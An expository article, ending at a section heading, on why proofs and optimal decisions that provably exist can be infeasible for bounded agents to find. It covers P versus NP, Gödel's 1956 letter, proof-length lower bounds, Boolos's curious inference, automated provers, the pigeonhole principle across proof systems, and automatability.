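# Proofs and optimal decisions that exist but are hard for bounded agents to find

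## Proofs, best decisions and the cost of searching for them

Many theorems guarantee that a proof, a best plan or an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) exists, whether or not they give a way to find it. Such a guarantee can be of little use to a bounded agent, which is any reasoner, human or machine, with limited computing time and memory. Suppose a lock opens on exactly one combination of binary digits, and the way to find it is to try them all. At a billion tries a second, the search takes at most about 18 minutes for 40 digits and up to about 38 million years for 80.

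Researchers began to study this gap as a subject in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1959 the Soviet mathematician Yablonski described problems where it is trivial to show that an object exists, and even to give a method for producing it, but the method takes too much work to carry out in practice. Sipser (1992), in *The History and Status of the P versus NP Question*, reprints the passage next to one from 1965 by Jack Edmonds. Edmonds had found a fast algorithm for a problem that anyone could already solve slowly, and he felt obliged to explain why this counted as a result. He argued that in practice, going from exponential to polynomial time often matters more than going from infinite to finite time.

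### Formal proofs and the completeness theorem

A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom, a premise, or a line that follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, one rule lets us derive "if 7 is a prime above 2, then 7 is odd" from "every prime above 2 is odd". Another rule lets us derive "7 is odd" from that line and the premise "7 is a prime above 2". Checking these lines requires no knowledge of numbers, because the rules concern only the form of the sentences. A computer can check even long proofs quickly.

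First-order logic is the standard logic of mathematics. Its sentences use "and", "or", "not", "if", "for every" and "there is". An interpretation fixes which objects a sentence is about and what its other words mean, and a sentence is valid if it is true under every interpretation. For example, "if someone loves everyone, then everyone is loved by someone" is valid. Its converse, "if everyone is loved by someone, then someone loves everyone", is not valid, because it is false when there are only two people and each loves only themselves.

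The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* calls a deductive system sound if no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete if every valid argument has a deduction. Soundness is easier to believe, since one can check the rules one at a time. Completeness is more surprising, because there are infinitely many interpretations, many of them with infinitely many objects, and nobody can check them all. Kurt Gödel nevertheless proved in a 1930 paper that every valid first-order statement has a formal proof, so a finite string of symbols is always enough to show that such a statement is true in every interpretation. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gödel completeness theorem*, the result extends to intuitionistic and modal logics, given a suitably generalised notion of interpretation.

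Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern theories, meaning sets of axioms about a particular subject such as whole-number arithmetic. If a theory is consistent, an algorithm can list its axioms, and they cover enough arithmetic, then some arithmetical sentence can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. The second theorem, as Detlefsen (1998) puts it in *Gödel’s theorems*, is that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. These results are compatible with the completeness theorem, which guarantees proofs only for sentences that follow logically from the axioms. An unprovable truth of arithmetic does not follow from them, because it holds for the ordinary numbers but fails in some other structure that also satisfies the axioms.

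### Listing every possible proof

Completeness means that every valid statement has a proof, so a search through all strings of symbols will eventually find a proof of any valid statement. The search goes through the strings in order of length, and alphabetically within each length, checks whether each one is a correct proof of the statement, and stops at the first that is.

Checking every string is impractical even for strings of 20 symbols, which is barely a line. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10³⁴ such strings, and checking them all at a billion a second would take some 300 quadrillion years.

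Worse than being slow, the procedure never halts if the statement is not valid, because no string on the list is a proof of it. Running a second search alongside, for a proof of the statement's negation, helps only when the negation is valid. Many statements are like the one about everyone being loved by someone, which is false for the two self-lovers and true for a single person who loves herself. Neither it nor its negation is valid, so both searches run forever, and at no point could someone watching tell them from a search that was about to succeed.

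Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order statement has a proof. It follows that no algorithm can calculate, from the length of a statement, a proof length beyond which the searcher can safely give up.

Whether a formula has a proof becomes decidable once the length of the proof is limited. Gödel asked about this version of the question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Sipser prints in translation. Given a formula F and a number n, a machine can determine whether F has a proof of n symbols, if only by trying every string of that length. Let φ(n) be the number of steps that the best possible machine needs in the worst case. Gödel knew that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, and he thought it quite possible that it grows no faster than n or n². If so, he wrote, machines could take over all of mathematicians'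 work on yes-or-no questions except the choice of axioms, because a mathematician could pick an n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no reason to think further about the problem. Von Neumann was dying of cancer, and it is not known whether he ever considered the letter. Gödel's question is close to what is now the main open problem in computational complexity.

### Measuring what a search costs

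Theorists count steps on a Turing machine so that the count does not depend on any particular computer. A Turing machine is an idealised device with an unlimited tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines each move. Though simple, it can carry out any procedure that an ordinary computer can, with at most a polynomial slowdown.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of size n, it takes at most c·nᵏ steps for some fixed c and k. It takes exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, at a billion steps a second, n³ steps take a thousandth of a second and 2ⁿ steps take about 40 trillion years. Using polynomial time as the boundary between practical and impractical algorithms is partly a convention, since n¹⁰⁰ steps would be impractical too. Michael Rabin defended it in 1966 on the grounds that the algorithms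 that existed then needed either up to about n⁴ steps or at least 2ⁿ, with few in between.

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources they require.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a manager can divide the whole staff into compatible pairs, given a list of which employees can work together. Edmonds's 1965 algorithm does this in polynomial time, even though the number of possible pairings grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the staff.

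NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone given such a group can verify it by looking up 44,850 pairs, but Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The central example in logic is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values makes a formula built from true-or-false variables true. The formula "p or q or r, but not both p and q, not both p and r, and not both q and r" is true when exactly one of the three variables is true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, as many as the lock has combinations. No method of opening the lock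 beats trying combinations, because it provides no information until it opens. A formula can be inspected, however, and a single clause may rule out half of all assignments, so the slowness of brute force on formulas does not prove that every method is slow.

coNP is the mirror image: here every "no" has a short certificate. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs to it, because one satisfying assignment refutes the claim. A correct claim of unsatisfiability needs a proof instead, and there the symmetry may break. Satisfying assignments are always short, as Atserias (2021), in *Proof Search and the Structure of Solution Spaces*, points out, while proofs that none exists could be exponentially longer.

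PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, and the first player wins if it comes out true. A certificate that she can force a win has to cover every reply her opponent might make, and no short certificate is apparent. But an algorithm can decide whether she can force a win by exploring the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory. It can check all assignments to a formula in the same way, so PSPACE contains both NP and coNP.

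A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. For example, colouring a map with three colours reduces to satisfiability. The formula has a variable for each pair of a country and a colour, and its clauses require that every country has a colour and that no two neighbours share one. It is satisfiable exactly when the map has a colouring, so a fast algorithm for satisfiability would also give a fast algorithm for map colouring. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-hard. Within a year Richard Karp had shown that a long list of familiar packing, routing and scheduling problems are equivalent to it, and the list has since grown into the thousands.

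### What rests on P ≠ NP

If P = NP, then every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it, so most results on the difficulty of proof search and planning are conditional. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP or some similar equality between classes holds. Some results are unconditional. Sipser recounts how Rabin, and then Hartmanis and Stearns, constructed problems that provably need more time than a given limit, whatever limit is chosen. But those problems were artificial, and no one knows how to apply the method to satisfiability.

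In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a computer-checked proof, written by an internal version of its model Claude, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about calculations built from additions and multiplications. The paper leaves P versus NP open, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reported. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He had earlier lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that satisfiability needs fully exponential time. Calling a problem NP-hard therefore means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for everything in NP, and that nobody knows of such an algorithm, but not that the problem needs 2ⁿ steps.

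Experts disagree on how soon P versus NP will be settled. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he now felt a proof was not far off. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", because a proof must rule out every possible efficient algorithm and mathematicians have no good approach to doing so. He also cautions that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, programs could handle the cases people care about perfectly well, because P and NP describe worst-case difficulty.

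### Best decisions

Decision theory has an existence guarantee that is much easier to prove than Gödel's. Give each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) · U(outcome).

A courier who wants to spend as little time as possible can choose between a motorway that takes 30 minutes nine times in ten and 90 minutes otherwise, and a back road that always takes 40. If utility is minus the minutes spent, the motorway has an expected utility of −36 and the back road −40, so the motorway is better.

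Most decisions come in sequences, so the agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation or history it may face. The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, the states might be the conditions of a factory machine (fresh, worn or broken), and the actions might be running it or repairing it each morning. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, usually with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1, so that an endless sequence still has a finite total.

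With three states and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 rules that assign an action to each state. Each rule has a value from a given starting state, and one of the eight values must be the largest, possibly tied with others, so a best rule exists. The same argument works for any finite set of options. An infinite set may have no best option. For example, someone who can name any whole number n and receive n dollars has no best choice. For a process like the factory machine, a standard theorem shows that a policy that also uses the past cannot beat the best of the eight rules.

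The proof also gives a way to find a best decision, which is to compute every expected utility and take the maximum. This is like searching for a proof by listing all proofs. Both methods are correct because they leave out no candidate, which is also why they take so much computation. An agent that makes ten choices between two actions, and receives one of two signals after each, may have to act after any of 1,023 possible signal histories. It therefore has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, a number with 308 digits.

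A search through finitely many policies always ends, whereas a search for a proof may not. But a proof can be checked once it is found, while someone who finds the best plan will not necessarily be able to tell that it is the best. A salesman can add up the length of a tour through fifty cities in a minute, but to show that it is the shortest he must rule out all the others. Some problems also have certificates of optimality. Edmonds described an assistant who gives his supervisor a solution together with information that makes it easy to verify that no better one exists. He noted that the assistant might still have to do an enormous amount of work to find both.

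### Three obstacles

For some problems, no algorithm exists. The classic example is deciding whether a first-order statement is valid, and some planning problems are also undecidable. Faster computers do not help, though special cases may be solvable. Sipser complains that the arguments of Church and Turing do not help identify the easier cases, because they rest on contrived self-reference. He hoped that a proof of P ≠ NP would be more informative.

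In other cases an algorithm exists but the answer is too long to write down. Atserias gives the example of Resolution, a proof system with a single rule. A Resolution proof that a formula with n variables is unsatisfiable never needs more than 2ⁿ steps, but with 500 variables a proof of that length would not fit in the observable universe. Policies can also become too long. If the agent with two signals faced 100 choices instead of ten, it would need a table of about 10³⁰ entries. Faster search would not solve this problem, but a different notation might. The one-line rule "do whatever the last signal suggested" specifies every entry in the table, and stronger rules of inference can shorten proofs.

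The answer may also be short but hard to find, like the combination of the lock or the 300 mutual friends. A lucky guess would find it at once, and a better algorithm might do so reliably. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question. An agent that has searched all day for a proof without success cannot tell from that failure alone whether there is no proof, every proof is too long to reach, or there is a half-page proof it has not yet tried.

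## How long the shortest proof can be

If an agent knew how long a statement's shortest proof could be, if it has one, it could try every string up to that length and, if none was a proof, conclude that the statement has no proof. No algorithm can compute such a limit for every statement of first-order logic. An algorithm can do so for propositional logic, which uses only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", but the obvious limit grows exponentially with the number of variables. Whether a much lower limit holds depends on the proof system.

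### No computable limit in first-order logic

Every valid first-order statement has a shortest proof. Let B(n) be the length of the longest of these proofs among statements of n symbols. A finite alphabet allows only finitely many statements of n symbols, so B(n) is a definite number for every n.

No algorithm can compute B, or any function g that is at least as large as B. If an algorithm could, a machine could decide whether a statement of n symbols is valid by computing g(n) and checking whether any string of up to g(n) symbols proves the statement. If some string does, the statement is valid. If none does, the statement has no proof at all, so by the completeness theorem it is not valid. But Church and Turing showed that no algorithm decides validity.

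It follows that B outgrows every computable function. For any computable function g, some valid statements of n symbols have no proof as short as g(n), even if g(n) is 2ⁿ or a stack of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. There must be infinitely many such statements, because a programmer could store a finite number of exceptions in a table and correct g to give a computable bound for every valid statement, which is impossible. The argument assumes only that the system is sound and complete and that a machine can check its proofs, so a better choice of rules does not help.

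Turing machines illustrate where the long proofs come from. For any machine M, there is a first-order statement that anything following M's rules from M's starting position eventually halts. This statement is valid exactly when M halts. The obvious proof follows the run step by step, and a machine with a short table of rules may run for a very long time before it halts. Sometimes a general argument can replace the step-by-step proof, but this can't always be possible, because then B would have a computable upper bound.

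### Gödel's speed-up theorem

The length of a proof also depends on the axioms. Gödel published a short paper about this in 1936. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) describes it as the first study of proof length. Gödel's paper concerns a sequence of theories of arithmetic. First-order arithmetic has variables only for numbers, second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. Each theory proves everything the previous one proves, and more.

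Gödel's theorem compares two neighbouring theories, one higher than the other. For every computable function h, some statement provable in both has a proof of k steps in the higher theory, for some k, but needs more than h(k) steps in the lower one. Gödel never gave a proof. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved the version that counts symbols. Counting steps is harder, because a single step can contain a formula of any length. In 1994, Buss proved a stronger version that counts steps. For some fixed k, there is a list of statements that the higher theory proves in at most k steps each. The lower theory also proves them all, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every statement on the list.

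When proof length is counted in symbols, the speed-up comes from a finite version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent theory T of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, but for each n it can prove the weaker statement Con(n), which says that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of Con(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero.

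Their proof uses a sentence φ stating that φ itself has no proof in T of at most n^δ symbols, where δ is a small positive number. If φ had such a proof, T could also prove that this proof exists, which would refute φ and make T inconsistent. So φ is true and has no short proof. T has a short proof of "if Con(n), then φ" that follows the same reasoning. Combining it with a short proof of Con(n) would give a short proof of φ, so Con(n) has no short proof either.

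Let n be a huge number with a short definition, such as an exponential tower of a hundred twos, and let Con(n) be the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. A stronger theory that proves T consistent can derive Con(n) in a few more lines, because Con(n) follows directly from T's consistency. T can also prove Con(n), but its shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down.

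### Boolos's curious inference

These consistency statements are about proofs, and it would be reasonable to suspect that only such self-referential sentences behave this way. In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published an example that does not mention proofs at all. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets it out with five premises:

1. f(n, 1) = s1, for every n.
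2. f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x), for every x.
3. f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)), for every n and x.
4. D holds of 1.
5. If D holds of x, then D holds of sx, for every x.

The conclusion is that D holds of f(5, 5), where 5 is short for ssss1.

If "s" means "the next number", then f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. The value of f(4, 3) is 65,536, but f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

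For small numbers, the first-order proof is easy. To prove D of f(2, 2), the first three premises give f(2, 2) = 4, and the other two give D of 1, then of 2, 3 and 4. The same method proves D of f(5, 5), but it needs a step for every number up to f(5, 5). Boolos showed that in a standard textbook system, every proof of the conclusion has at least f(4, 4) symbols, even if it uses lemmas to take fewer steps. He called writing out such a proof "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility". Benzmüller and Kerber (2001) point out in *A Lost Proof* that larger numbers in the conclusion can make the first-order proof longer than any given length.

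The proof takes about a page in second-order logic, which has variables for sets of objects as well as for objects. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains sx whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set, which makes N the smallest inductive set. The main step is to show that f(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are.

Let M be the set of all n such that f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. The number 1 is in M because f(1, 1) is s1, which is in N, and if f(1, x) is in N, then so is f(1, sx), which is two steps after f(1, x). Now suppose that n is in M. Then f(sn, 1) is s1, which is in N. If f(sn, x) is in N, then f(sn, sx) is f(n, f(sn, x)), which is in N because n is in M. So sn is in M. M is therefore inductive and contains all of N.

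The rest of the proof is short. The number 5 is in N, so f(5, 5) is in N. By premises 4 and 5, the objects with property D form an inductive set, so D holds of everything in N, including f(5, 5). The proof doesn't require calculating f(5, 5), and the proof for f(1000, 1000) is the same except for longer numerals.

If the set variables of second-order logic range over all sets of objects, no system with checkable proofs can prove all of its valid statements. This limitation does not matter to someone who only wants to prove first-order statements, since the second-order rules include the first-order ones.

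### Whether automated provers find the short proof

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave Boolos's problem to automated theorem provers that work in higher-order logic, which allows variables for sets, functions and sets of sets. No prover could solve it without help. The researchers then added definitions of "inductive" and "f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set". With a limit of 300 seconds, the prover E found a proof in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. E's proof took 45 inferences. With the two definitions merged into one, E needed about a third of a second, but none of the other provers succeeded. In *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2025), the proof-finding tool of the proof assistant Isabelle also timed out without the definitions and succeeded with them.

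The result surprised the researchers, because the provers found all the lemmas themselves and needed a person only for the definitions. They trace the failure to a design choice about the cut rule. Cut lets a proof establish a lemma once and use it anywhere, even if the lemma involves notions absent from the statement to be proved. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to rewrite any first-order proof without cuts. Proofs without cuts are easier to search for, because the prover does not have to consider every possible formula as a lemma. But removing the cuts can make a proof enormously longer, and a prover that never introduces them cannot find the short proof. Benzmüller and colleagues expected later provers to introduce useful definitions on their own, perhaps with the help of machine learning.

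Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much of this kind of saving existing proofs achieve. He compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, the main library of the proof language Lean. For each proof, he estimated how much shorter it could be if its author proved every repeated piece once and reused it, and how much of that saving the author had achieved. The AI-written proofs achieved 31% of it and mathlib 73%. Part of the gap comes from the AI systems' heavier use of automatic proof commands, but among proofs that use none, the figures are still 55% and 86%. Lemmas can also make a proof longer. Removing the intermediate claims would have shortened 40% of the AI-written proofs and 13% of those in mathlib.

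### Gödel's letter and proofs of at most n symbols

A searcher who cannot calculate a safe length can still choose one. This is the setting of Gödel's question to von Neumann about whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. In the letter, Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, writes ψ(F, n) for the number of steps a machine needs to answer the question for the formula F. His φ(n) is the worst case over all formulas:

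φ(n) = max ψ(F, n), taken over all F.

The maximum is finite because a proof of F contains F, so a machine can reject any formula longer than n symbols at once.

Gödel hoped for slow growth, like kn or kn² for some constant k, which he described as reducing the number of steps from N, the number of candidates, to log N or (log N)². An alphabet of 50 symbols gives 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, strings of length 100. If N is 10¹⁷⁰, log₂ N is about 560 and (log₂ N)² is about 320,000.

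He gave two reasons for taking this possibility seriously. The only lower bound he could see was φ(n) ≥ kn, and reductions of this size occur in other problems. His example was deciding whether a number leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by a given prime. Trying every square works, but the theorem of quadratic reciprocity gives the answer in far fewer steps. He also asked how fast a machine could test whether a number is prime. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test in 2002, which justified his optimism about that problem.

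Buss (1995) showed in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that deciding whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete when n is given in unary, as a row of n strokes. The problem is then in NP because such a proof is no longer than the input, so it is short enough to serve as a certificate. If n were written in decimal, a seven-digit n could allow a proof of a million symbols, and writing out the proof could take time exponential in the length of the input.

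A reduction from satisfiability shows why the problem is NP-hard. The reduction turns a propositional formula with variables p₁ to pₘ into the first-order statement "if a has property T and b lacks it, then there are objects x₁ to xₘ such that …", followed by the formula with "xᵢ has T" in place of each pᵢ. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the statement has a proof of polynomial length, which substitutes a for xᵢ when pᵢ is true and b when it is false, then checks the result. Otherwise, the statement is not valid and has no proof. A fast way to detect short proofs would therefore also solve satisfiability. Buss showed that the problem stays NP-complete for propositional logic, where every tautology (a formula true under all assignments) has a proof and only the proof's length is in question.

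If a machine existed with φ(n) close to kn², P would therefore equal NP. For this reason, Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, regards the letter as arguably the first statement of the P versus NP problem. The letter came to light only around 1989, so it had no influence on the field's early development.

Gödel stated the lower limit φ(n) ≥ kn without a proof. Buss proved it for ordinary Turing machines in the same paper. He assumes that a machine M answers every such question correctly in far fewer than n steps, and builds a formula that says, in effect, "M does not accept this formula within δn steps", for a small constant δ. If M accepted the formula in that time, the formula would be false, and M would have wrongly reported that it has a proof. So M does not accept it, and the formula is true. A record of M's run proves the formula, and most of Buss's work goes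 into compressing this record to at most n symbols. But then the formula has a proof of the permitted length, so M was wrong not to accept it, which contradicts the assumption. Buss also showed that even a machine that can guess needs at least about n/log n steps, as Cook had conjectured.

This leaves a huge gap between a lower limit of about n steps and the exponential number needed to try every string. In his 2021 lecture, Buss argues that the true number is nearer the upper end. His premises are that mathematical discovery is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together, and that some of this difficulty takes the form of questions about proofs of moderate length. The conclusion follows, but calling the difficulty inherent assumes much of the answer to Gödel's question. Mathematicians may find mathematics hard only because nobody has found the right algorithm.

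Gödel was right to measure proof length in symbols rather than lines. Buss (1991) shows in *The undecidability of k-provability* that in a standard first-order system, no algorithm can decide whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines. A line can be any length, so there are infinitely many candidate proofs even for a small k.

### Proof systems for propositional logic

In propositional logic, a truth table can prove any tautology. A formula with m variables has a table of 2ᵐ rows, so there is a computable limit on the length of the shortest proof. Whether every tautology has a proof of polynomial length is a much harder question. Stating it precisely requires a definition of what counts as a proof.

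Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, define a proof system as a function f, computable in polynomial time, that maps strings to tautologies and reaches every tautology. If f(x) = A, then x is a proof of A. For an ordinary textbook system, f maps a correct proof to its last line and any other string to a fixed tautology such as "p or not p". The definition requires only that proofs are easy to check, that they prove only tautologies, and that every tautology has a proof.

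Cook and Reckhow proved that some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies if and only if NP = coNP. If such a system exists, a short proof certifies that a formula is a tautology, so the problem of recognising tautologies is in NP. Every problem in coNP reduces to this one, so all of coNP lies in NP, and by symmetry the two classes are equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then every tautology has a short certificate that an algorithm can check quickly, and the formula together with its certificate can serve as a proof.

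Most theorists expect that NP and coNP differ, in which case every proof system lacks short proofs for some tautologies. Proving that they differ would also prove P ≠ NP, because P = NP implies NP = coNP. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no standard textbook system has short proofs for all tautologies, but they could not prove it. Researchers have since tried to prove this for one system at a time, starting with weak ones.

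Resolution is a weak proof system. It works on clauses, which are lists of variables and negated variables joined by "or". Its single rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". To prove a tautology, one writes its negation as a set of clauses and applies the rule until the empty clause appears. The empty clause is false under every assignment, so the original clauses cannot all be true. Logicians call such a derivation a refutation.

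A Frege system, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, allows any propositional formula as a line of a proof. It has a finite list of rule patterns, and you can substitute any formulas for the letters in them. The rules must be sound and strong enough to derive every logical consequence of any given formulas. A typical choice is modus ponens (from A and "if A then B", derive B) together with a few axiom patterns. Even proving "if A then A" takes three axioms and two uses of modus ponens in the system that *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) uses to train an AI prover.

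The exact choice of rules in a Frege system hardly affects the length of the shortest proof. Cook and Reckhow show that an algorithm can translate proofs between any two Frege systems with the same connectives in polynomial time, increasing the number of lines by at most a constant factor. The gap in proof length between Resolution and Frege systems is much larger, as the pigeonhole principle shows.

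### The pigeonhole principle

If three pigeons sit in two holes, at least two of them share a hole. To state this in propositional logic, call the pigeons a, b and c, and let a1 mean that pigeon a sits in hole 1, and so on. There are six variables. Three clauses require that every pigeon has a hole: "a1 or a2", "b1 or b2" and "c1 or c2". Six more forbid sharing, one for each pair of pigeons and each hole, such as "not a1 or not b1". No assignment makes all nine clauses true. A truth table would confirm this in 64 rows, but Resolution needs only 11 steps:

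| Step | New clause | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a2 or not b1 | "a1 or a2" and "not a1 or not b1" |
| 2 | not b1 or not c2 | step 1 and "not a2 or not c2" |
| 3 | not b1 or c1 | step 2 and "c1 or c2" |
| 4 | not b1 | step 3 and "not b1 or not c1" |
| 5 | b2 | step 4 and "b1 or b2" |
| 6 | not a2 | step 5 and "not a2 or not b2" |
| 7 | not c2 | step 5 and "not b2 or not c2" |
| 8 | a1 | step 6 and "a1 or a2" |
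| 9 | c1 | step 7 and "c1 or c2" |
| 10 | not c1 | step 8 and "not a1 or not c1" |
| 11 | the empty clause | steps 9 and 10 |

In words, if b were in hole 1, then a would have to be in hole 2, which would leave no room for c. So b is in hole 2, and a and c collide in hole 1.

With n pigeons and n − 1 holes, the number of clauses grows only like n³. For ten pigeons there are 90 variables and 415 clauses. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest Resolution refutation grows exponentially with n. He considers the arrangements that place all but one of the pigeons in separate holes. He shows that any refutation must contain long clauses to deal with these arrangements, and that each long clause deals with only a small share of them, so the refutation needs exponentially many long clauses. Even someone who guessed every step correctly would have to write down a proof of exponential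 length.

People can easily prove the pigeonhole principle by induction. Suppose n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes without sharing. If we remove the last pigeon and close the last hole, any other pigeon that was in that hole can move to the removed pigeon's hole. Now n − 1 pigeons fit into n − 2 holes without sharing. Repeating this eventually puts two pigeons in one hole without sharing, which is impossible.

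Stephen Cook turned this argument into a proof in extended Resolution, which allows new variables that abbreviate formulas. Grigori Tseitin had suggested the idea earlier. With three pigeons and two holes, pigeon a is in hole 1 after the move if it was there already, or if it was in hole 2 and c was in hole 1. The proof therefore introduces a variable for "a1, or both a2 and c1", and a corresponding one for pigeon b. The nine clauses imply that both new variables are true and also that they are not both true. For n pigeons, each round introduces new variables that abbreviate formulas in the previous round's variables, and the whole refutation has polynomial size.

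Cook and Reckhow carry out the same construction in extended Frege systems, which are Frege systems with abbreviations, and get a proof with on the order of n⁴ lines and n⁵ symbols. Without abbreviations, the number of lines would be about the same, but each round would triple the length of the formulas, so the longest would grow exponentially. They show that, in general, abbreviations may greatly shorten the lines of a Frege proof but cannot greatly reduce the number of lines.

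In 1987 Buss showed that ordinary Frege systems have polynomial-size proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Until then, it had seemed possible that they, too, lacked short proofs. Buss used compact formulas that count in binary how many pigeons have a hole and how many holes are occupied, rather than induction on the arrangement. A single Resolution clause cannot express such a count.

| Proof system | What a line may contain | Size of the shortest pigeonhole proofs |
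|---|---|---|
| Resolution | a clause | exponential (Haken) |
| Extended Resolution | a clause, with new variables as abbreviations | polynomial (Cook) |
| Frege | any formula | polynomial (Buss) |
| Extended Frege | any formula, with new variables as abbreviations | at most about n⁵ symbols (Cook and Reckhow) |

All four systems are complete, so each has a proof for every number of pigeons, but whether those proofs are short enough to write down depends on the system. An agent that searches only for Resolution proofs will run out of time on a modest number of pigeons, however cleverly it searches. Switching to a stronger system would make short proofs available, but they can still be hard to find.

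Much less is known about tautologies that might be hard for Frege systems. In *Some remarks on the lengths of propositional proofs*, Buss (1995) collected the best lower bounds on proof length known at the time. These bounds are far below exponential, and he wrote that they were quite easy to obtain. Haken's theorem shows that the pigeonhole principle has no short Resolution proofs, but it gives no reason to think that any particular tautology lacks short Frege proofs.

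## Finding a short proof when one exists

An agent may know that a formula has a short proof and still be unable to find it, because trying every string takes time exponential in the length of the proof. In the late 1990s Maria Luisa Bonet, Toniann Pitassi and Ran Raz defined what it would mean for a proof system to allow an efficient search. Arteche, Atserias and colleagues (2025), in *The Proof Analysis Problem*, state the definition as follows. A proof system S is automatable if, for some constant c, an algorithm can take any tautology φ and output an S-proof of it in at most

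(|φ| + size_S(φ))ᶜ

steps. Here |φ| is the size of the formula and size_S(φ) is the size of its shortest S-proof. In Resolution, the input is an unsatisfiable set of clauses and the output is a refutation.

The definition measures running time against the length of the shortest proof because an algorithm needs at least that long to write a proof down. Resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formulas are exponentially long, so every algorithm that outputs them takes exponential time. Such an algorithm can still meet the definition, because resolution has no shorter refutations of these formulas. Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, explain that the bound includes |φ| because a short refutation may use only a few of the clauses, while the algorithm needs time to read them all.

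With an automating algorithm, a bounded agent would also know when to stop searching. If the algorithm has run for (|φ| + k)ᶜ steps without finding a proof, then φ has no proof of size k or less.

An automating algorithm may output a proof that is longer than the shortest one, provided it is only polynomially longer. Finding the shortest proof is harder. Kazuo Iwama showed in 1997 that deciding whether a formula has a Resolution refutation of a given size is NP-complete. *Short Proofs Are Hard to Find* (Mertz, Pitassi and Wei, 2019) states that even finding a proof within a constant factor of the shortest is NP-hard in all standard systems. These results left open whether Resolution is automatable, because an automating algorithm could return a proof whose length is the square or cube of the shortest proof's length.

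If P = NP, every proof system is automatable. Deciding whether φ has a proof of at most k symbols that begins with a given string is in NP when k is written in unary. An algorithm could therefore double k until a proof exists, then build the proof one symbol at a time. So showing that some system is not automatable requires either assuming at least that P ≠ NP or proving it.

A system S is weakly automatable if an algorithm can find proofs within the same kind of time limit, possibly in some other fixed system. For example, it might output a Frege proof whenever a short Resolution refutation exists. This is enough for an agent that only wants to know whether φ is true.

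### Tree-like Resolution

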